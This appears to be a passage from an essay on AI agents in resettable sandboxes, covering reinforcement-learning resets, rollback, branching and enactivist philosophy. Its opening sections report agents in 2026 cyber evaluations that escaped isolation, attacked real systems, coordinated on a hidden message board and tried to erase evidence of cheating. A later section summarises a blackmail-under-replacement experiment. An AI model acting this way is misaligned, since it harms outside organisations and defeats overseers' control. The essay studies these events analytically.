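In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that some agents had gone beyond their practice targets during cybersecurity tests and affected real systems. The testers had set the agents puzzles such as breaking into a practice target to find a hidden piece of data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that the company had meant to isolate from each other and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one person from Redwood Research examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message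 board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic's test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests. Neither company knew they were online, and Anthropic's prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models gained access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic counted four incidents in a later review. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI had turned internet access on deliberately so that agents could download the tools they needed.

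| | OpenAI | Anthropic (first report) | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Extent | About 700 agents joined the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs reviewed | 10 of 122 runs |
| When the agents acted | 11–13 July (main attack) | From April | 25–28 July |
| When the testers found out | 19–20 July | 23–24 July | 28 July |

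The affected companies could repair some of the damage quickly, for instance by cancelling stolen passwords and access keys and issuing new ones. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked, it learned that they already had been. AISI worked with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove what the agents had left there. In AISI's most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

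Other effects lasted. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real computers. Another model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. At Hugging Face, agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Deleting such copies doesn't make anyone who has read them forget the contents, as with the misdirected diagnosis in the previous section. The Hugging Face incident also led OpenAI to delay training its most advanced models and lock away the weights of the model mainly responsible.

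Some traces affected later runs. AISI reports that one agent left accounts and files on GitHub, with instructions for using them, and that later agents found and used them. Restarting the sandbox therefore didn't guarantee a fresh start, because the accounts and files were still on GitHub.

OpenAI had a similar problem with a shared service from which agents installed software. After the agents overloaded it in early July, staff rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the agents' message board. By 8 July, agents had set up another one. The rebuild didn't change the models' weights, so it didn't remove their tendency to send unauthorized messages. OpenAI found that such communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

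### What the agents took to be real

Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model that published the package, considered early in its run whether it was on the real internet, and wrote that if so, publishing the package would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognize the organizations vouching for the security of its connections and because the computers gave the year as 2026. When real security scanners began installing the package, the model took them for part of the exercise.

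Mythos 5 and the people testing it both thought it was working in a disposable environment, but strangers' computers were running the package. The testers would not have expected to need to restore anything outside the test. This is the reverse of the hidden-checkpoint case, in which somebody could restore a world that its inhabitants thought was unrecoverable.

The other two Anthropic models eventually recognized that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 did so in all four of its runs but never stopped for that reason, and in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target had no connection with the exercise, after it had already broken into the company's system. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents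 that weren't part of a controlled comparison.

OpenAI's agents had fewer grounds for thinking that Hugging Face was part of their test. METR found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the task, and several agents wrote that it wasn't. One reasoned that the attack was outside its scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. These findings are hard to reconcile with Fortune's (2026) earlier suggestion, made in July, that the agents might not have considered their work cheating.

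AISI says it can't yet tell when its agents understood they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought the scenario was fictional. It describes the evidence so far as mixed.

Together, the reports suggest that mistaking the real world for a simulation can contribute to harm, but harm can also occur without that mistake. Whether a target is real is also separate from whether the agent has permission to attack it. Professional security testers routinely attack real systems with the owners' consent.

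### Whether suspecting a test changes what a model does

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments from 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of email at an invented company, where the model faced replacement and had compromising information about an executive. The researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was being tested.

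In that experiment, the model behaved better when it said it was being tested. Mythos 5, by contrast, published the package after concluding that the internet around it was simulated. This may be because the two tests seemed to call for different behavior. An agent that recognizes the blackmail scenario as a test can guess that its examiners hope it will refrain from blackmail, while an agent in a hacking exercise has been told to break in and has no obvious reason to hold back if it believes nothing is real.

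This evidence is limited because the blackmail experiment compared runs by whether the model's output described the scenario as real, and whatever produced that description might also have produced the blackmail. A model's written reasoning also may not describe what determines its behavior. A better experiment would tell agents at random that the same sealed environment is real or simulated, and compare what they do. Anthropic acknowledges that telling its models they had internet access might have changed how they behaved toward real systems.

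### Losses that agents treated as permanent

The agents at OpenAI also misjudged which consequences were final for themselves. Many had worked out the hidden answer to their task in a way the test didn't allow. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their run and fail any agent that had found the answer this way, so they called such an agent "poisoned". They spent much effort looking for ways to remove the evidence. But OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found the answer. According to METR, the agents could have submitted it and passed.

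Like the Replit agent, they wrongly thought something was beyond recovery. Their mistake also made some of them more willing to take risks. Agents on the message board asked for volunteers for experiments that might end the volunteers' runs, and "poisoned" agents were popular candidates because they seemed to have nothing left to lose. One poisoned agent with a large remaining budget reasoned that its "own utility" might already be "near zero" and called the sacrifice rational. Another hesitated, calling the decision "irreversible", and METR did not confirm whether it went ahead.

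The agents were sometimes right that a consequence was final. Their machines occasionally reset to an earlier state, and the agent then carried on. One agent, urged by another, tried to trigger such a reset, and its run ended. Over the next ten minutes, the others went from waiting for it to return to warning everyone that the effect was permanent.

An ordinary reset also took the agent's memory back to an earlier point but left its messages on the board. Agents apparently began saving notes there so they would still have them after a reset. An agent could then read about work it no longer remembered doing, just as the restored agent could find its own payment on a bank statement.

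In one message, a volunteer was asked to accept "permadeath", a term from video games in which a character who dies can't come back. The agents stood to lose their remaining budget and a chance of passing, and the word isn't evidence that they had lives to lose. The dispute over whether a goal set by someone else gives an agent a stake applies to them too. OpenAI lost much less when a run ended, since several agents were sometimes working on the same task and the company could have started another.

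METR says the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so it relied heavily on AI models to search and summarize them. It suspects these models may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The quotations show what particular agents wrote but are weaker evidence of how common such reasoning was.

### How sharp the line is between sandbox and world

These cases all support a sharp line between reversible and irreversible actions. No checkpoint held by the testers could undo the removal of data from companies, the package's run on 15 computers or the maintainer's dealings with invented people. Bybit could likewise replace its customers' money but could not cancel the theft.

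Real cases do not divide neatly into tests that can be reset and live systems that cannot. In the Replit case, Lemkin's database was part of a live business, but a rollback could still restore it. The DAO theft involved real money belonging to thousands of people who had no common operator, yet most of them agreed to reverse it. OpenAI's message board was on the company's own computers, inside what was supposed to be a closed test, but resetting one agent's machine left the board unchanged.

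Whether someone can restore a thing therefore depends on whether their copy or their authority covers it. Sandboxes are usually built so that one operator's copy covers nearly everything in them, which is usually not true of the outside world. The labels "sandbox" and "world" are therefore useful in practice, but they can mislead when a test has an open connection or a business has a good backup.

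Anyone who thinks an agent is situated only if its acts are final has to decide how final they must be. In Knight's case, the same program made all the trades in the same 45 minutes, and the exchange applied its rule to cancel some and let the rest stand. The rule made an enormous difference to Knight's owners, but it is hard to believe that it also made the program situated when it bought one stock and not when it bought another.

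## Learning from many reruns compared with learning along one life

Operators often keep a run's score after discarding the run. Developers use these scores to change a model's weights, so an agent can get better at a task through thousands of attempts, even though later runs start with no record of them. An infant learning to walk also makes thousands of attempts, but one after another in a single body that nobody resets. Someone who thinks resettable environments lack something important might expect the agent to learn less than the infant, or to learn something different.

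### How a group of attempts produces a lesson

In six of the eight runs from the noon checkpoint, the agent deletes samples.csv and fails the tests, and it passes in the other two. The developers give each passing run a reward of 1 and each failing run 0. These rewards are hard to use on their own, because a pass means much more on a task the model usually fails than on one it always passes.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) therefore compares each run with the rest of its group. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method with DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics, and later used it on a larger scale for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. Each run gets a score called its advantage:

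Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the run's reward, μ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. For two successes in eight runs:

μ = 2/8 = 0.25

σ = √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8] = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433

success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then makes the tokens in the two successful runs more likely and the tokens in the six failed runs less likely, in proportion to these scores. Every step in a run gets the same score, so a harmless command in a failed run is penalized along with the deletion. This should average out over many groups, since harmless commands also appear in successful runs.

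If all eight runs pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A single success among eight gets +2.65, because the rewards are less spread out and the formula divides by a smaller number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, since it gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. Some programs divide by seven instead of eight when they calculate σ, which changes our two scores to +1.62 and −0.54.

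### Why the attempts share a start

A learner needs to know how well an attempt went compared with the alternatives. Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict how the alternatives would have gone. GRPO runs them instead, so it needs no critic.

Suppose that half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. If the eight attempts were at eight different tasks, most of the variation in their rewards would come from the tasks:

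all tasks together: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

attempts at the same task: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

These figures are variances, the squares of the standard deviations. Giving every attempt the same task removes 64% of the variance (0.16 out of 0.25), and the rest comes from the agent's actions and from chance.

The same reasoning applies partway through a task. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model complete one run, then restores the sandbox to the steps where the model's choice of action was most uncertain and tries other continuations from each. It scores each continuation against the others from the same point, which provably removes the variance due to everything before the branch. In tests on a small Qwen model, the method raised success on a simulated shopping site from 62.1% with GRPO to 67.8%, and on the software faults in SWE-bench Verified from 24.0% to 29.8%.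 Checkpointing added at most 4.2% to the time.

The comparison may not have been quite even, because the branching method seems to have used up to 13 attempts per task where GRPO used 8. But a version without branching reached only 62.4% on the shopping site when it was also given 13 attempts. The location of the branches mattered too. Branching where the model was most confident gave 60.8%, because the model mostly repeated the same continuation.

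A comparison like this can't show whether the agent should have reached the branching point. Suppose four continuations start just after the agent has deleted samples.csv, and in one of them it recovers the file from Git. If each run is scored against the average of the other three, the successful run gets +1 and the others get −⅓ each. These scores add up to zero, so on balance they don't penalize the deletion, which all four runs share. To learn from that mistake, the model needs runs that start before the deletion.

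### Starting in the middle of someone else's run

In training phone and computer agents, Chai and colleagues decide where to start by looking at how the model is doing. A stronger model first completes each task, and the team saves checkpoints along the way. At each checkpoint, the model in training proposes its next action eight times. The team keeps the checkpoints where these proposals disagree enough, measured by the chance that two of them differ:

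D = 1 − Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (8 × 7)

where nⱼ is the number of proposals for action j. If five proposals are to tap one button and three are to tap another, D = 1 − (20 + 6)/56 ≈ 0.54. A split of six to two gives 0.43, just below the team's cutoff of 0.45.

The model first practices single steps at these checkpoints, earning a reward when it chooses the stronger model's action. It then practices longer stretches. On a task it sometimes completes, it starts from the last chosen checkpoint and tries to finish from there. Each time it can do so reliably, the start moves back one checkpoint, until the model does the whole task. Restoring a checkpoint took about 3 seconds, while repeating ten actions to reach the same screen took 11 to 16 seconds.

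The team then tested the models on new tasks, always from the beginning:

| Training | Phone tasks | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None on these environments | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| GRPO from the beginning of each task | 47.7% | 45.8% |
| Imitating the stronger model's runs | 48.2% | 50.8% |
| Chai and colleagues' method | 50.2% | 57.9% |

The method also needed 56% to 61% fewer steps in the environment than GRPO. Checkpoints don't explain all of the improvement over GRPO, because the method also had help from a stronger model and GRPO did not. Imitation had the same help and did worse on new tasks. However, there were only 60 new computer tasks, so chance may explain part of that gap.

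When a model starts from one of these checkpoints, its context contains actions that another model took, such as opening the app and finding the right menu, and it continues as if it had taken them itself. This is about as far from the enactivist idea of historicity as training can get, but the learner still improved at doing whole tasks alone. By the end of training, however, Chai and colleagues started more than 80% of the practice from the beginning of a task.

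### Go-Explore

Returning to saved states became well known through *Go-Explore* (2019), a method for games in which rewards are rare. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues identify two reasons why earlier learners failed at such games. The learners lost track of promising places they had found, and the random moves they made to explore often stopped them from getting back to those places. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the game to that moment, tries about a hundred random moves, and adds any new situations to the archive.

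In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game on which most methods had done poorly for years, Go-Explore's trained agents averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. With some extra information about rooms and keys, they averaged over 1.7 million, more than the human record of 1.2 million. On a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf, a standard algorithm earned no reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore produced reliable behavior in 99% of cases.

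But the exploring stage produces a list of button presses rather than a skill, and the list works only if the game responds in exactly the same way each time. A second stage therefore adds randomness to the game and trains an agent to reach the same results. This stage uses resets too, starting the learner near the end of a successful run and moving the start back, much as Chai and colleagues do. The list was brittle because it came from a game that always behaved the same way, and training with randomness fixed this even though it still used resets.

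Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that has to play its way back to a saved situation. With the extra information, it averaged 97,728 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, far fewer than the version that restores the game but about twenty times the human average. Once it had learned to get past an obstacle, it could use that skill elsewhere, and it found over four times as many new situations by following what it had learned as by moving at random. An agent may therefore learn something useful by having to play its way back, although this one still started each game afresh.

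### Learning to put things back

A physical robot can't be restored from a checkpoint, so a person usually has to put things back by hand between attempts. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train a robot to do this itself. One policy (a rule for choosing actions) attempts the task, and a second policy returns everything to the starting position. For each action the first policy proposes, the second estimates whether it could still return everything afterwards. If the chance looks too low, the second policy takes over before the robot carries out the action.

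In a simulation where a robot pushed a puck, this method needed half as many outside resets as ordinary training and reached the same performance slightly more slowly. In a simulation of a runner near a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many resets and led to better final performance, because the runner spent less time at the bottom of the cliff.

The team also had a robot learn to catch a ball in a cup without any resets. Once it had caught the ball, it earned the highest reward by keeping it in the cup, so it stopped practicing and never learned to catch a ball that started below the cup. The robot with two policies tipped the ball out and tried again. Nothing in this task was irreversible, so the robot without resets failed because it had no reason to go back to the beginning.

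Other methods use experience to estimate which moves are irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes one that estimates whether a change is more likely to happen in one direction than in the other. For example, a vase is far more likely to fall off a table than to jump back onto it. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes this approach for looking only a fixed number of steps ahead and using the same cutoff everywhere. It instead keeps a running estimate, based on past outcomes, of how reversible moves are.

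### A single life that cannot be lost

*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that get one attempt. Its example is a robot that has to fetch something from a collapsed building where it practiced before the collapse. The agent has up to 200,000 steps to finish, and nobody intervenes. The team ran four simulated tasks ten times each, adding something unfamiliar, such as a strong wind or hurdles on a running track.

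An ordinary learning algorithm that kept learning during each attempt finished 19 of the 40 attempts. It tended to drift into unfamiliar situations and stay there. A method that rewarded the agent for returning to situations like the better ones from its earlier practice finished 35. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ordinary algorithm struggles because it had not needed to recover from mistakes when it could be reset.

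If they are right, resets can leave a gap in what an agent learns. But the gap may come from the choice of state that the resets return to. An operator can also save a checkpoint just after a mistake and start eight runs from it. In some, the coding agent might look for a copy of samples.csv in Git, and in others it might edit the tests so that they pass without the data. With suitable rewards, it would get plenty of practice at recovering, even though every run starts from a saved checkpoint.

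The "single life" is also much safer than the name suggests, because Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from any mistake and start it with skills from ordinary training with resets. It would not count as a life in Jonas's sense, since nothing the agent does can end it.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, remove that assumption. Their simulations have a setting that makes mistakes harder to recover from while keeping the task achievable. In one, a robot arm pushes an object toward a target, and the setting moves the target closer to the edge of the table. The share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% among agents trained without resets, but stayed at zero among agents trained with them.

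Simple arithmetic explains why carrying on is so dangerous. If each step has a chance ε of trapping the agent for good, its chance of still being free after t steps is (1 − ε)ᵗ. With a risk of one in a thousand per step:

after 1,000 steps: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

after 5,000 steps: 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

An agent that is reset every 100 steps has about a 90% chance of avoiding the trap in each run, and each reset frees it if it was caught. The result is less bleak if the agent learns to avoid the trap before it gets caught. One method that planned ahead was often caught while exploring, but it eventually found a way to cross a trap fast enough to escape.

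Resets, unsurprisingly, help agents that would otherwise be stuck. In a second, more informative comparison, Shaik and Venkataraman added a shelf just below the table, where the arm could reach a fallen object. The object left the table just as often, but no run ended with it out of reach. The task was equally difficult in both versions, so irreversibility must have caused the failures.

Making mistakes final mostly stopped the agents in these simulations from learning. A climber who falls to her death learns nothing from it either. The existentialists never claimed that finality makes for good training, but anyone who hopes that agents would learn more deeply if their actions were irreversible has to explain how they would survive long enough to learn.

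One answer is to learn from a long life in which most mistakes are survivable. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents should learn from continuing streams of experience, not just short, separate episodes. According to Metacast's *Sutton and Silver* (2025), a notice for a podcast about the paper, their reason is that progress from imitating human data is leveling off. One of their examples is a health assistant that follows a person's sleep and exercise for months and adapts its advice.

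GRPO can't train an assistant on that stream as it happens, because the same person can't live through the same winter eight times. The developers could simulate the person, or train a critic to predict how the winter would have gone with different advice. Either way, they would have to estimate outcomes that they could observe in a resettable environment. In return, the assistant could learn things about this person that no simulation contains. Silver and Sutton's paper is an argument for a research program, though, and doesn't include an experiment comparing the two ways of learning.

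### Infants, fish and mice

Infants learning to walk practice a great deal and can survive their mistakes. Adolph and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, recorded infants of 12 to 19 months during free play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, mostly walking in short bursts along winding paths. At that rate, six active hours a day would include about 14,000 steps and 100 falls.

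So animals also learn from many attempts, and often from many failures, but they never get the same starting state twice. An infant who has fallen has to get up from wherever the fall happened, a little more tired and perhaps without the toy. If the next attempt goes better, nobody can tell whether the improvement came from placing a foot differently or from having had more practice. Eight runs from one checkpoint avoid this confusion. But the infant gets practice at recovering, and meets constantly changing conditions, without anyone having to plan either. Chen and colleagues' agents lacked practice at recovering, and Go-Explore's developers had to add changes in conditions.

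Two studies suggest that a single course of development also produces differences that neither genes nor planned conditions explain. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, studied Amazon mollies, fish whose young are clones of their mother. They raised each fish alone from birth in matching tanks. The fish still developed consistent differences in behavior, and raising others with more company did not change the size of these differences.

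In *Emergence of Individuality in Genetically Identical Mice*, Freund and colleagues (2013) kept 40 inbred mice together in a large enclosure full of things to explore. As the mice got older, they differed more in how they explored, and those that ranged more widely had more new nerve cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. This correlation doesn't show whether exploring led to more new cells or the new cells led to more exploring.

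We can't tell from either study how much of the difference was due to chance. "Near-identical" tanks may differ in ways that matter to a fish, and the researchers couldn't raise the same fish again to check. Researchers can, however, train the same model again. He and colleagues trained each of their models three times with different random seeds, and the success rates typically differed by one or two percentage points. This shows that the same starting weights can lead to different results, but not that the trained models had lasting differences in character like those of the fish.

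### Whether the weights have a history

An enactivist could accept that reruns produce skill but still argue that they do so without a history. No single agent lived through the eight runs one after another, and the developers kept only some numbers from them.

This is true of the runs, but the weights go through a single sequence of changes. Each update starts from the weights the last one left, and the current weights determine what the model tries next. Suppose that, early in training, the agent happens to succeed a few times by opening files before it deletes them. That habit becomes more likely, and the agent tries other approaches, such as asking the user, less and less. If it stops asking altogether, training can't reward it for asking. An early accident has then closed off a possibility, which resembles what Di Paolo and colleagues mean by history more than anything within a single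 run does.

Developers can also undo changes to a model's weights. Chai and colleagues saved their model's weights during the first stage of training and began the second stage from whichever set had scored best, discarding any later changes. With stored seeds and deterministic software, they could in principle repeat the entire training. But Lenski's frozen bacteria suggest that a system can still have a history even if it can be restored to an earlier state.

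The bacteria are a better comparison for the weights than the infant. A bacterial population changes because some members leave more descendants than others, and a bacterium that dies early affects the population but carries nothing forward itself. Likewise, each of the six failed runs changes the weights slightly and then ends. A defender who identifies the agent with a single thread should therefore say that the agent was born with its skill, as a foal is born able to stand within hours because of what happened to its ancestors. A defender who identifies the agent with the model can say that it acquired the skill, but not that it lost the file for good.

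An enactivist can object that the infant who fell and the child who walks are one continuous living body, while the agent's weights stay fixed during each run and change only afterwards, in a process the agent takes no part in. This is a stronger objection than that the agent can't remember its practice, since adults can't remember learning to walk either, and their walking still has a history. The objection about continuity wouldn't apply to an agent that updated its own weights as it worked, even if somebody kept copies of them.

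### What would show that the difference matters

Existing experiments rarely separate the effect of resets from the effects of other changes that usually come with them. An agent that gets resets sees the beginning of the task more often, sees the results of its own mistakes less often, and can't get stuck. Any of these could explain a difference in what it learns. The experiments without resets used simulated robots and similar simple systems. A language model may behave differently because its training text already describes many mistakes and how people fixed them.

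A more informative experiment would train three copies of one model for the same number of steps. The first would start every task in a freshly reset environment. The second would work in the same repository for weeks, with its earlier mistakes left in place and enough backups to survive them. The third would have its environment reset to checkpoints from the second copy's run, including those just after a mistake. The researchers would then test all three on new tasks, on already damaged repositories, and on how careful they were before deleting something.

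If the second copy did better than the first but no better than the third, the benefit would come from the situations it had met, which resets could supply. If it also did better than the third, the unbroken past itself would seem to help. Researchers would need to repeat this with many copies to rule out luck. They could also restart some of the copies halfway through with the same inputs to measure how much of any difference between them was due to chance, which Bierbach and his coauthors could not do with their fish.

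## Whether trial and rollback is a form of imagination

People often find out what an action would do by imagining it. Someone with a sofa and a narrow door can picture the sofa standing on end before lifting it. An agent in a sandbox with checkpoints can also take the action, see the result and undo it. Suppose the coding agent that has to free disk space saves a checkpoint, deletes samples.csv and runs the tests, which fail. It rolls back and clears the package cache instead, and the tests pass. It rolls back again and compresses old logs to see how much space that frees. Clearing the cache freed more, so the agent clears it again and keeps the change.

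If the earlier deletions were a kind of imagining, rollback would be less of a problem for anyone who links situatedness to commitment. Thinking through three job offers before accepting one doesn't make a person less committed to the job. But the agent actually deleted samples.csv and ran the tests without it, which is more than considering the deletion.

### Several branches, of which one survives

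*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a way for an operator to run alternatives side by side instead of one at a time. When the agent branches, the original files become read-only, and each branch gets a private layer for its own changes, so several branches can edit the same file differently without affecting each other. A branch that succeeds, for instance by passing the tests, can commit, meaning the system copies its changes into the original files. Once one branch commits, its siblings become invalid because the files they started from have changed. A branch that fails can abort, and the system discards its layer. Branches can also have branches of their own, which commit only to the branch they came from.

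Wang and Zheng built BranchFS, the part that handles files. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the original directory held 100 files or 10,000. The time to keep or discard a branch depended on how much had changed in it.

| Size of the changes | Commit | Abort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 0.317 ms | 0.315 ms |
| 100 KB | 0.514 ms | 0.365 ms |
| 1 MB | 2.1 ms | 0.89 ms |

A language model typically takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds to reply, so these delays would add little to an agent's running time. But BranchFS branches only files. A Linux system call that would also branch processes and their memory is still a proposal. Aborting a branch also doesn't recall a network message that has already been sent, so Wang and Zheng suggest holding messages back until the branch commits, much as Gray's databases postpone real actions.

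### Trying actions and predicting them

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a web agent that searches by trying actions on imitation websites. A language model proposes up to five actions for a page, and the program carries them out. The model then rates each resulting page as a success (1), on the way to one (0.5) or a failure (0). The program averages 20 such ratings for each page and continues from the most promising one. To return to an earlier page, the program resets the website and repeats the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position or text that the agent has typed. On the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, a test that requires agents to understand images, search raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%.

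Nobody can reset a real shop after an agent has placed an order, so Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replace trials with predictions in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*. In their system, WebDreamer, a language model describes what each proposed action would change and scores the descriptions before the agent clicks. On 233 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent succeeded 17.6% of the time without planning, 23.6% with prediction and 26.2% with tree search. Tree search solved only about six more tasks than prediction and took just over four times as long. On 100 tasks on real websites, where the team could not run tree search, prediction raised success from 26% to 37%.

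WebDreamer did best when it looked only one step ahead. At two or three steps, the model began to propose actions that weren't available on the page it had predicted. In Koh and colleagues' experiments with real trials, success on a subset of 200 tasks rose from 32% at a depth of one step to 37% at five. The two teams used different tasks, but the contrast makes sense, because an agent that has actually reached a page can see which buttons are there, while errors in a predicted page carry over into the next prediction.

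*Rollback* (2026) combines the two methods for robots. Its search starts from a robot's real experience but runs inside a learned video model, where a program can rewind to an earlier decision and try another action.

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted and real results of actions, using an agent that operates desktop software. At each step the agent proposes three actions, and a judge (the same language model with a different prompt) picks one. In one version, the judge receives predictions of each action's result. In another, for each action, the researchers save the virtual machine, carry out the action, take a screenshot of the real result for the judge, and restore the machine. The table gives success rates on 360 tasks, with up to 50 steps each and a tutorial for each task.

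| What the judge sees | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No future results | 46.8% | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| Predictions, one step ahead | 40.2% | 54.0% | 71.7% |
| Real results, one step ahead | 43.1% | 57.5% | 70.7% |
| Predictions, three steps ahead | 39.3% | 52.3% | 71.4% |
| Real results, three steps ahead | 47.5% | 58.0% | 72.3% |

With the two Qwen3-VL models, real results were more useful than predictions, but hardly better than not looking ahead at all. Looking ahead did help Qwen3-VL-32B when it had no tutorial. With Qwen3.8-27B, the versions differed little. The judge's main weakness was that it often failed to recognize progress or a finished task, even when it could see the real outcome.

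An earlier experiment also found that accurate trials alone do not ensure better results. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a clone of their environment, where they could try actions before taking them for real. Average success fell for six of the models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Forcing the models to try actions in the clone first made the results even worse. Some models planned repeatedly without making progress. Newer, stronger models may use a clone better.

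Rollback does better than starting over. *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that searching from saved intermediate states beat two complete attempts by 20 percentage points, though only on a selected set of command-line tasks. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, says its later system Waypoint matched the success rate of 20 independent attempts in under ten minutes and eventually exceeded it.

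### Three attempts and an email

Suppose one attempt at repairing a program succeeds 40% of the time, and the operator runs three and keeps one that works. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.6³ = 1 − 0.216 = 0.784

or about 78%. This assumes that the attempts are independent. If the agent always succeeds on 40% of programs and always fails on the others, three attempts work no more often than one.

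The calculation also assumes that the operator can tell which repairs work. If the tests wrongly accept one failed repair in ten, each attempt has a 46% chance of passing (40% good repairs and 6% bad ones), and at least one of the three passes about 84% of the time. An operator who keeps the first repair that passes gets a good one about 73% of the time and a bad one about 11% of the time. Koh and colleagues found that the quality of the check mattered a good deal, as their search solved 37% of the 200 tasks when GPT-4o rated the pages and 43.5% when it used the test's own scoring.

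Suppose the agent in one branch emails a customer to say that the repair will require a new data format. The tests fail, so the operator discards this branch and keeps another that doesn't change the format. The 78% figure is still correct, because it measures only whether some attempt works. It doesn't measure the effect on the customer, who may already be converting files for the discarded repair.

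More attempts also mean more chances to send an email. If each attempt has a 20% chance of sending one, the chance that three attempts send at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the customer replies and the agent in another branch reads the reply, the attempts are no longer independent.

### Internal simulation and Tetris

In *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception*, the neuroscientist Germund Hesslow (2002) explains thinking as a simulation with three parts: the brain can begin an action without moving the body, it can produce something like a perception without input from the senses, and one can set off the other. Someone who imagines tilting the sofa "sees" it tilt because past experience has linked the movement to the sight. In *The emulation theory of representation*, the philosopher Rick Grush (2004) similarly holds that the brain contains emulators, models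 of the body and its surroundings that respond to commands roughly as the real things would. The brain can run them while the body stays still.

WebDreamer fits these accounts fairly well because it produces an expected result without performing the action. The clone in Qian and colleagues' experiment works like an emulator that makes no mistakes. An agent that deletes samples.csv and rolls back does not need an emulator, because it gets the result from the sandbox. The agent can therefore discover something it could not have predicted, such as a program that depends on the file for no apparent reason.

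A study of the video game Tetris offers a closer comparison. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, observed that players often rotate a falling piece more than they need to. Rotating a piece 90 degrees on screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the rotation takes about a second. Kirsh and Maglio call the extra rotations epistemic actions, because they make the problem easier to solve without necessarily bringing the piece closer to its final position. They distinguish these from pragmatic actions, which bring the player physically closer to the goal.

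The first time an agent clears the cache in a sandbox, it does so to find out what will happen, because trying is easier or more reliable than predicting. A Tetris player does something similar by turning a piece to see how it fits. But turning the piece back does not roll back the game, because the piece has kept falling. The agent can undo the whole trial inside the sandbox, though it cannot recover the time and computing the trial used.

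Many exploratory actions need no rollback because they change nothing. Zhai and colleagues therefore put reading a file and querying a database in a separate class from reversible actions. Our agent could have found out that samples.csv held the test data by opening the file instead of destroying it.

Enactivists are less inclined to explain imagination by internal models. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson argues that people who visualize something mentally enact a possible experience of seeing it, rather than looking at a picture in the head. An enactivist could therefore accept that exploring with real objects and imagining are closely related, but would probably deny that a software agent does either in the full sense, because it has no experience to enact. The comparison below leaves this objection aside and covers only whether trial and rollback plays the same part in an agent's decisions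 as imagination plays in a person's.

### Whether the trial is uncommitted and guides the later act

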